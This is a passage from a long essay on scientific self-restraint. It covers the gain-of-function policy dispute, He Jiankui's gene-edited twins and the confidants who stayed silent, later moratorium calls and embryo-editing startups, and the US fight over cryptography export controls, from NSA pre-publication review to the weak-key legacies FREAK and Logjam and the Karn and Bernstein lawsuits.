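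If Gronvall is right about the chilling effect, compliance figures will look excellent. A scientist who could lose federal funding for five years by misjudging whether an experiment is allowed may drop permitted experiments as well as prohibited ones. The rule would then stop dangerous work, but it would also stop some permitted research that violation records don't capture and nobody has measured. That would give virologists who favour some limits a reason to oppose this one.

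The disagreement has also spread to virus discovery, which falls outside the usual meaning of gain-of-function research because finding a virus does not enhance it. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but prohibited it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers objected that this conflicted with the programme's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). A critic of virus discovery might still argue that collecting unknown viruses and bringing them into laboratories creates its own risk.

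The projects suspended in 2025 stayed suspended under the new policy. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift the suspension once the review body existed and agencies had issued guidance, which was due within 120 days. In mid-November, as that deadline arrived, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks changes in federal research rules, still listed the projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for the guidance. By then, some investigators had waited more than a year to learn whether the prohibition covered their work.

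## Why did broad agreement not prevent the first gene-edited babies?

Virologists argued over whether their field needed new limits, but geneticists disagreed much less about making children from edited embryos, because hardly anyone thought it was safe. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, describe the opposition as near-universal even before November 2018, when the world learned that twin girls had been born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. They find it perplexing that he could go ahead after telling so many scientists what he intended.

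Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo and then starting a pregnancy with it. The child may carry the change in every cell, including the cells that produce eggs or sperm, and may pass it on. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses "germline editing" for the same change when the embryo never leaves the laboratory. Somatic editing changes other cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

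He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, in which a short piece of RNA guides a protein to cut a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable a gene or copy in a sequence the researcher supplies. Older editing tools needed a new protein for each target, while CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA, so many more laboratories could use it. But the protein can cut in the wrong place, and an edited embryo can become a mosaic, with different edits in different cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they may miss the faulty ones, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains.

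### Agreement on "not yet"

In January 2015, 18 people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss what CRISPR made possible. Two groups of scientists published warnings that spring. Edward Lanphier, who chaired Sangamo BioSciences, and his co-authors wrote in *Nature* that germline editing was "dangerous and ethically unacceptable" and suggested a voluntary moratorium. David Baltimore and others wrote in *Science* that scientists should "strongly discourage" clinical use but encourage research on how well the technique worked. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, pointed out that the second group also stressed the promise of curing genetic disease. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* says that even these few scientists had no clear consensus on a solution.

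The same year, Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University reported the first CRISPR editing of human embryos, using discarded ones that could not develop. Zou and colleagues write that most Western scientists disapproved. Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended the experiment because nobody meant to implant the embryos, but he too thought scientists should not make edited children.

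In December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers included Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, and Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had shown how to turn CRISPR into an editing tool. Their statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues), said that any clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The National Academies' official text also left the final authority to each nation and recommended revisiting the question regularly.

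Scientists could work on the safety condition, but nobody was responsible for finding out whether society agreed, and the organisers did not say how this would be judged.

Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, identified a problem with the safety condition too. The Asilomar strategy worked because biologists could study a risky organism in containment before anyone used it more widely. Guttinger argued that research and use can't be separated this way in human genome editing. Researchers can test an embryo in a dish to see whether an edit landed in the right place, but they can't learn from it how an edited person will develop, so the first child would be an experiment however long they waited.

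In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". The committee neither recommended starting trials nor called for a moratorium or a ban. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain published a similar report in July 2018.

Chinese rules were clearer but lacked force. Two ministries issued ethical principles in 2003 that ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but Chen and colleagues note that these were not legally binding. No Chinese law dealt directly with germline editing, according to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, and the relevant provisions were scattered across several ministries' rules.

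When He Jiankui's work became public, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had helped write the 2017 report, asked him whether he understood its principles and those of the Nuffield report. He replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Nobody else seems to have agreed, and it is unclear whether he believed it himself, since in early 2017 he had told a meeting in California that making gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". But the vague criteria allowed him to claim that he had complied, which a clear prohibition would not have.

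### How He Jiankui proceeded

He had taken his PhD under Michael Deem at Rice University in Houston and then worked at Stanford for the DNA sequencing specialist Stephen Quake. In 2012 he set up a laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, with a reported $6 million from a city scheme for attracting researchers home. He also founded Direct Genomics, which licensed one of Quake's inventions. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reconstructs much of what followed. Chen and colleagues add that He came to own or hold large stakes in at least seven companies and was worth several billion yuan. A researcher with that much money depends less on grant committees, which might have questioned his plans.

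According to investigators from Guangdong province, he began assembling a team in June 2016, six months after the Washington summit. He planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, in the embryos of couples in which the husband had HIV. Clinics can already keep such fathers from infecting their children by washing the sperm before fertilisation, and his team did this too. The edit was supposed to protect the children from catching HIV later.

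In March 2017 he applied to HarMoniCare, a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen, for ethics approval. The application carries seven signatures, including that of the ethics committee's chairman, a former director of Direct Genomics. The hospital later said the committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected forgery. The provincial investigators concluded that He's team had forged the ethics papers, but published no evidence.

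A Beijing AIDS group helped He Jiankui find volunteers, and eight couples enrolled. The consent form called the project "AIDS vaccine research". Chen and colleagues write that He did not tell the couples that sperm washing could prevent infection at birth. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had other people take the men's blood tests, according to the investigators.

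The first attempt at a pregnancy failed, but by April 2018 a woman was pregnant with twins, who were born that October. Neither girl had the exact natural mutation that He Jiankui had hoped to reproduce. One had an edit in only one of her two copies of the gene and would not be protected from HIV.

He deceived regulators but was much more open with other scientists. In July 2017, a month after the first couples met him to discuss consent, he described his CCR5 work at a Cold Spring Harbor conference and warned the audience to go slowly. He did not mention the trial there, but he told many people about his plans in private.

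### Sixty people who knew or suspected

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's public relations adviser, listed about sixty people outside the study, whom he called the "circle of trust", who knew or suspected what He was doing before the news broke. The list may overstate how many people knew, because it includes those who only suspected and because Ferrell had a professional interest in showing that his client had not acted alone. But several people described their own part to Cohen, whose article is the main source for the accounts below.

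| Person | Connection | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem | Former PhD adviser | Attended the first consent meeting, June 2017 | Said that the couples understood the risks. His lawyers later said he had not met anyone whose embryos were edited |
| Yu Jun | Genome scientist, adviser to Direct Genomics | Attended the same meeting | Says he paid little attention and did not know of plans to implant embryos |
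| Stephen Quake | Former supervisor at Stanford | The plans early on, then the pregnancy | Advised against it, then urged proper ethical review |
| Bill Efcavitch | Adviser to Direct Genomics | The plans early on, then the pregnancy | Asked why He would risk his career |
| Steve Lombardi | Business consultant | The ambition, from August 2017 | Looked for investors and told him to deal with the ethics |
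| William Hurlbut | Bioethicist at Stanford | That He wanted to do it | Tried repeatedly to dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus | Stanford doctor, co-author of the 2017 report | The plan and the supposed ethics approval, January 2018 | Rebuked him for at least half an hour |
| Craig Mello | Nobel laureate, adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy, April 2018 | Objected by email and asked to be left out of it |
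| Pei Duanqing | Co-author of the 2017 report | The implanted embryos, if He's reported account is right | Strongly criticised him, by the same account |

Most of these sixty people disapproved, and some said so forcefully. Mello wrote to He Jiankui that he was "risking the health of the child" he was editing. But none of them is known to have warned a regulator, university or newspaper.

He Jiankui's secret was easier to keep than the number of confidants would suggest, because he had chosen most of them himself and told them separately. They were former supervisors, business contacts and advisers to his company. Someone who heard in private that a former student had an unwise plan could easily have seen it as a personal matter.

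Criticising He Jiankui may also have felt like doing enough. Porteus was angry when they met, and afterwards assumed he had dissuaded him. Hurlbut hoped that a friendly relationship "might preempt foolish behavior", and going to the authorities would have ended it. But relying on persuasion meant relying on He Jiankui to be honest, and neither man knew that the trial was well under way because he never told them.

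Quake and Lombardi urged He Jiankui to take the ethics seriously, and Quake told him to get proper approval. This was reasonable advice for most medical research, but the summit's organisers had called any clinical use irresponsible, even with a local committee's approval. Treating the matter as paperwork let He Jiankui appear to comply by producing a signed form. Quake replied "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" when He Jiankui told him of the pregnancy.

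He's American confidants also had no obvious agency to approach about a clinical trial in Shenzhen, and the summit's organisers had not set one up. Colleagues who heard about Martin Cline's patients in 1980, by contrast, could go to NIH, which funded him. Hurlbut said afterwards that people "weren't clear what to do". That excuses those who heard only of He's ambition more than those who learned of a pregnancy. Reporting the pregnancy could not have prevented the twins' conception, and it might have exposed their parents. But a report in the spring or summer might have stopped a second woman's embryo transfer, since she was still in the early stages of pregnancy when He spoke in Hong Kong in November 2018.

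He Jiankui had registered the trial on an official Chinese website. Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found the entry and published the news on the eve of a second international summit, in Hong Kong. As with the insulin experiment and Cline's patients, the public learned of the breach from a reporter.

Later inquiries did little to establish who should have acted. Stanford cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without releasing details. Rice was still investigating Deem in August 2019. The president of He's university wrote to Stanford accusing Quake of helping to direct the experiment, but Quake's account contradicts this. The university had called for an independent international investigation, but none had taken place by then. In December, MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) still described the accounts from American researchers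 and universities as incomplete or equivocal.

### Punishment in China and a refusal in Russia

More than 100 Chinese scientists immediately signed a declaration calling the experiment "crazy", and He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, told the audience there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

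He does not seem to have expected this. The *People's Daily* website published an article celebrating the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted it. Chen and colleagues suggest that he was hoping for the acclaim he was used to in China. If so, his colleagues' disapproval failed to deter him partly because he underestimated it. Those who had criticised him in private had attached no consequences to their criticism.

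On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences. The judges convicted them of practising medicine illegally because China had no specific offence of making gene-edited babies. The legislature soon created one. A new Civil Code took effect in January 2021 and an amendment to the Criminal Law in March, according to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*. Zou and colleagues write that Chinese law now prohibits implanting edited human embryos in a person or an animal.

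After the scandal, the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov looked likely to be the next to create gene-edited babies. He proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness and argued that parents, not scientists, should make the decision. Zou and colleagues report that he never carried out the plan because the Russian authorities had not approved it.

Rebrikov disagreed with the international consensus more openly than He Jiankui had, but he did less to undermine it. By announcing his plans, he gave his government a chance to refuse permission, and he seems to have accepted that he needed it. Like Fouchier with his export licence, he objected to a limit but did not evade it. Someone surveying opinions before 2018 would probably have judged Rebrikov the greater danger, because He Jiankui was publicly calling for caution.

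### A formal moratorium, or standards and review

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing and an international framework to govern it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) notes that the signatories came from seven countries and wanted to stop only the creation of genetically modified children. They supported embryo research in the laboratory and somatic treatments for patients.

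The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had also called clinical use irresponsible, but they declined to call for a ban and wrote that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. This pathway would include standards for laboratory evidence, the competence of the people running trials and professional conduct. Lander had helped to write the 2015 summit statement with Baltimore and Doudna. Its wording had suited both people who wanted a moratorium and people who wanted to prepare for trials, and the difference between them became obvious only after someone had broken the agreement.

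Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, blames the scientific leadership. In his view, the 2017 committee helped give rise to He Jiankui's experiment by failing to draw a clear enough line. Charo replied by asking whether anyone could believe that He Jiankui would have stopped if her committee had recommended a moratorium. Richard Hynes, another member of the committee, called it "straining the facts" to say the report had given He Jiankui any licence.

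Charo is probably right about He, who ignored a Chinese rule against implanting edited embryos and, if the investigators are correct, forged documents to get around others. But the wording of a rule also affects the people who might report a violation. A flat prohibition would have made it harder for a confidant to respond that the trial only needed better ethical review. However, Porteus and Mello thought the experiment was plainly wrong and kept quiet anyway, so a moratorium might have changed little without someone to receive reports.

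Scientific institutions mostly chose to set standards for heritable editing. In 2020 an international commission published recommendations on how clinical use might one day proceed, though its members found it "difficult to envision" a way of checking every cell of an embryo before implanting it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In 2023 the organisers of the third international summit said heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

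### Companies and a new call to wait

On 27 May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposed stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who went ahead, and restricted access to equipment and materials. The declaration has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, but the 2015 statement included nothing like these sanctions.

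These organisations represent the scientists and companies that develop somatic treatments. They say premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field, so they have a commercial as well as an ethical reason to oppose it. Their support for a moratorium is probably sincere, but most of their members would give up nothing, because they have no plans to edit embryos.

The people who did have such plans were starting companies. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It became Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. In September 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Tie had since started Origin Genomics in New York, which aims to show that the benefits of editing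 disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Lucas Harrington, a former student of Doudna's, founded another company, Preventive, and says it is still doing preclinical research, according to *Build-A-Baby* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics). Bootstrap Bio reportedly wants to edit embryos too, and advertises the prospect of greater intelligence.

American law gives these companies a reason to lobby. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes such pregnancies illegal. Like the embryo-research ban of the 1990s, the clause lapses unless Congress renews it. Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the clause. Tie's new company has promised to work only in the United States and to obey American law.

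Others have looked abroad. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, and a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream suggested implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and said that with good funding "you could probably get this done" in one to two years. The three organisations that called for the moratorium estimate that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

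The medical market looks too small to explain this interest. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Researchers estimated in 2019 that embryo editing might help in fewer than a dozen American births a year, in families where every embryo would inherit the disease. There are more such couples in some other countries, perhaps thousands for sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa. Berry concluded, and wrote on one of his slides, that the real use of the technique was enhancement. Scientists and the public oppose that use most strongly.

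Suppliers could make bans harder to evade. The Broad Institute, where scientists developed two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR, forbids germline modification in its written licences. But non-profit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, and a clinic in a permissive country might ignore the terms.

### Is support for restraint weakening?

Some respected scientists now work with the companies. Preventive's advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing, a newer form of CRISPR, and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University. Amato thinks editing should begin with couples who have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child, and worries that some people in the industry are naive about the risks. Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organise all three summits, told Undark that the technology was not ready but was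 "definitely getting there".

Governments' positions may be shifting too. South Africa's health department issued guidelines in May 2024 that Zou and colleagues call more encouraging than those of other countries. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, a study of the South African dispute, argues that debates about governing the technique have often been less about ethics than about how people interpret legal texts.

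Organised opposition continues. In November 2025, the three organisations asked regulators, funders and journals to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursued heritable editing outside established frameworks (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*). Their allies do not always agree on what that requires. When the Hastings Center invited Tie to a public debate in April 2026, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* asked whether Hastings was normalising embryo editing by lending her its credibility.

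The biggest change is that the safety condition seems closer to being met. In June 2026, researchers reported editing human embryos with base editing, which changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) described this as a step that might make engineered embryos possible. The method fixed some mutations but created others, according to a Chemical & Engineering News headline that ISCT collected.

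Many scientists who objected mainly to the risks will probably support trials if the risks fall far enough, which would be consistent with what they said in 2015. There has been much less progress on the other condition, broad societal consensus. If companies treat safety as sufficient, scientists who endorsed both conditions will have to decide whether they still insist on consensus.

### One defector, or only one?

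Baltimore first concluded that self-regulation had failed, but he and Lovell-Badge later took a more measured view. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, they write that they know of no further attempts at heritable editing, even though He Jiankui had shown how easily someone could do it badly. They are reluctant to credit the summit statements for this, and they acknowledge that nobody monitors the whole world.

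Their reluctance is justified, because other things could explain the restraint. Few couples need the technique, many countries forbid it, and anyone attempting it needs an IVF clinic as well as a laboratory. The prison sentence in December 2019 may also have deterred others. The years since then are therefore a poor test of what agreement can do by itself. The period between the first summit and the twins' birth is a better test, because scientists, at least in China, were relying mainly on one another's restraint. The breach came less than three years after the summit.

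How serious this failure was depends on the agreement's purpose. It did not keep three children from being used in a premature experiment, but embryo editing has so far not become an accepted practice. He's experiment did not make it pointless for others to refrain, as publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus would. His punishment may have discouraged others from following him, but Stein (2025) reported that since leaving prison he has become defiant and promised to resume work on gene-edited babies.

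## What happened when cryptographers opposed export controls?

Unlike He Jiankui, who urged caution in public and broke the rules in secret, American cryptographers fought their restrictions openly, in print and eventually in court. The rules controlled exports and never banned the study of encryption, but the government defined "export" so broadly that it could cover a conference talk with foreigners in the audience or, later, a file on a public website.

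### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, hardly anyone except governments bought encryption equipment. The State Department classed all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose, so an exporter needed a separate licence for each product and customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A foreign army with good American encryption could hide its messages from the NSA.

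Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that agency officials also feared published research would show foreign governments how weak their own codes were. They worried it might also help those governments attack American codes, which often stayed in service for decades.

Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other in code. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way round this. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 4, raises 5 to the power of 4, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 4. Bob secretly picks 3, does the same and sends her 10. Alice then raises 10 to the power of 4, Bob raises 4 to the power of 3, and both divide by 23. Each gets a remainder of 18, which becomes their key without either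 of them having sent it. An eavesdropper could work it out by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to do it with well-chosen numbers of 600 digits or more.

Diffie and Hellman's technique let strangers communicate secretly over a computer network, which made encryption useful to businesses. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine, the agency regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had found it without access to secret material. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised another public-key system, RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and they received 7,000 requests.

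Diffie and Hellman already distrusted the NSA. They had campaigned against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data, because they thought its 56-bit key was too short. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Documents declassified much later show that the NSA had tried to get IBM, which designed DES, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and had settled for 56. The critics were right about the key, but the suspicion that the agency had also planted a hidden weakness seems to have been wrong. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, notes that other changes the NSA suggested seem to have made DES stronger.

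### A letter to the engineers

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

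Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which areas of research he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. He now went to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, and argued in a memo that poor commercial encryption was a threat to national security. Schwartz advised him that publishing was lawful, but that the export law was vague enough that a prosecutor might disagree. He added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not pay any fine or go to jail for him.

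Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were about to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell. They wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families they let Hellman speak for them and stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action. The New York Times reported that the letter had still dissuaded several postdoctoral students from presenting their own work. Unlike Hellman, they did not have tenure or a university behind them. The warning, which was unofficial and had doubtful legal backing, silenced some of the most junior people in the field but did not keep the main results secret.

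The government had a firmer legal basis for controlling patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date and mentioned no right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. Wallerstein describes a furor in the press but no defiance of the orders. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October.

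### Telling the NSA without asking its permission

Inman had become director of the NSA just as Meyer wrote his letter. He thought the only buyers of encryption outside government were drug dealers, so he was puzzled that academics cared about it. He went to California to ask the academics why, and they told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers. He still worried that foreign governments would use the new methods, so he sought a law that would restrict cryptographic research much as the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear secrets. He found no support for it in Congress or the Carter administration.

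At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

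Under the terms they recommended, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the committee's view.

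Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. In a minority report, he argued against any restraint. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that the voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. He estimated that the field had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Even if the 46 papers had arrived over two years, they would have made up at least about 23% of the field's output. Many researchers who thought the government had no right to stop them from publishing were evidently willing to let it review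 their papers.

Accounts differ on how long the procedure lasted. In 1996 the National Research Council reported that it was still in effect, that the NSA had requested few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both could be right if the procedure formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

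Cooperation was easy for these authors because they did not have to wait for the NSA's answer and could ignore it. In 1980, however, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the research, told Adleman that he must hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected to this clause and negotiated a different one. MIT pointed out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts, but it was unwilling to make publication depend on the agency's consent.

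The voluntary system was also never tested on the kind of paper NSA officials worried about, a "blockbuster" containing a radical breakthrough, so nobody knows whether an author would have suppressed one at their request. Their control over grants had already failed to stop RSA. The agency had reviewed and approved the NSF proposal that paid for Rivest's part in it because, according to the agency's internal history, the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

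### Forty bits, a chip and a free program

By the early 1990s, companies wanted to sell encryption inside ordinary software. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved methods could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but it would have needed roughly 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, because there are 65,536 (2^16) times as many.

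The limit did not fully suit the NSA either, because its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which intercepted messages to record, and widespread use of even weak encryption would have overwhelmed it. In April 1993 the White House proposed a different compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold a copy of the key in two parts so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Almost everyone who wrote to the government about the plan opposed it. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, but its use was voluntary, so opponents could defeat it by not buying it. AT&T put the chip in a telephone, but few others wanted the chip.

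Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the program text that programmers write and read, in a typeface that made it easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not try to stop the book. To prosecute Zimmermann, it would have had to explain why the same text was a munition online and protected speech on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and put a working program online.

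### Companies complied and individuals published

Compliance with the export controls depended more on what people had to lose than on what they thought of the rules. Nearly everyone outside government disliked the rules, including the companies that followed them most carefully.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version in American shops with keys of up to 128 bits. Foreigners could download the internet version, so it had the weaker encryption the export rules allowed. Most Americans downloaded it too, because that was easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew about it and made the effort to install it. Another company told the National Research Council that it had removed all cryptography from a product, including functions it could have exported, because it expected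 difficulties with the licence.

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and could not hide what it sold there. In terms of the decision rule described earlier, detection was almost certain and defying the rules brought little benefit, since officials could block the company's next product. Some companies told the National Research Council that they were "effectively at the mercy of" the regulators and therefore had an incentive not to criticise the process in public.

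Companies looked for lawful ways around the rules. One method was to sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which then added the encryption. RSA Data Security announced a partnership in which Chinese government scientists would write new encryption software that might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export from the United States.

People who gave away their programs had no sales to lose and did not need a licence for their next product. Publishing was also likely to raise their standing among colleagues. Diffie and Landau write that most researchers ignored the law and that compliance was low among people who published open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. They give no figures, and both opposed the controls, but their account fits how easily PGP spread.

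Some people did comply with the controls, however. Kerberos, an MIT program that checks the identity of computer users, contained a little encryption code, and most of the sites that distributed it removed that code to avoid breaking the rules. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, said he had censored his own publications for fear of violating them. Zimmermann avoided punishment for publishing, but only after a long criminal investigation that few people would want to go through.

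### Weak keys that outlasted the rules

The rules also limited the public-key part of an exported product, where two computers agree on a secret key. A product could get quick approval only if the numbers used in this step were no longer than 512 bits, or about 155 digits. American websites had to support these short keys so that customers with exported browsers could connect securely. Many website operators never turned off this support after the limits ended in 2000.

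In March 2015 a team that included researchers from the French institute Inria announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the site offered a 512-bit RSA key. Several major browsers would accept this weak key even though they had not asked for one. By then anyone could break a key of that size in hours with about $100 of rented computing time. The attacker could then read or change whatever the user sent.

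Two months later, many of the same researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method. The method uses a public number, which was 23 in the example of Alice and Bob and is much larger in practice. Most of the computation needed to break the method depends only on this number, and many websites shared the same one. After a week of computation on a common 512-bit number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Around 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

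It isn't clear whether anyone had used either flaw to steal information. Much of the blame belongs to programmers and website operators, who had 15 years to remove the weak keys. But the keys were there because companies had complied with the export rules, and the government had never wanted to spy on the Americans who used these websites.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested whether export controls treated printed code and code on disk differently. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with several programs printed in the back. The department said yes, but when he asked about a diskette containing the same programs, it classified the diskette as a munition. In March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of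 State*. Judge Charles Richey wrote that the law barred courts from reviewing the department's classification of items as munitions, and he rejected Karn's constitutional claims as "meritless". An appeals court sent the case back the next year, after the rules had changed.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle for both scientific and political reasons. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein built Snuffle from a hash function partly to show that this distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, the paper describing it and the instructions in English. He sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper.

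A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, but the appeals court let the government keep enforcing the rules while it considered the case. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), agreed with him by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had unlimited discretion to refuse, the process had no firm deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges emphasised that their decision was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought that most people exported source code to use it and hardly ever to discuss it.

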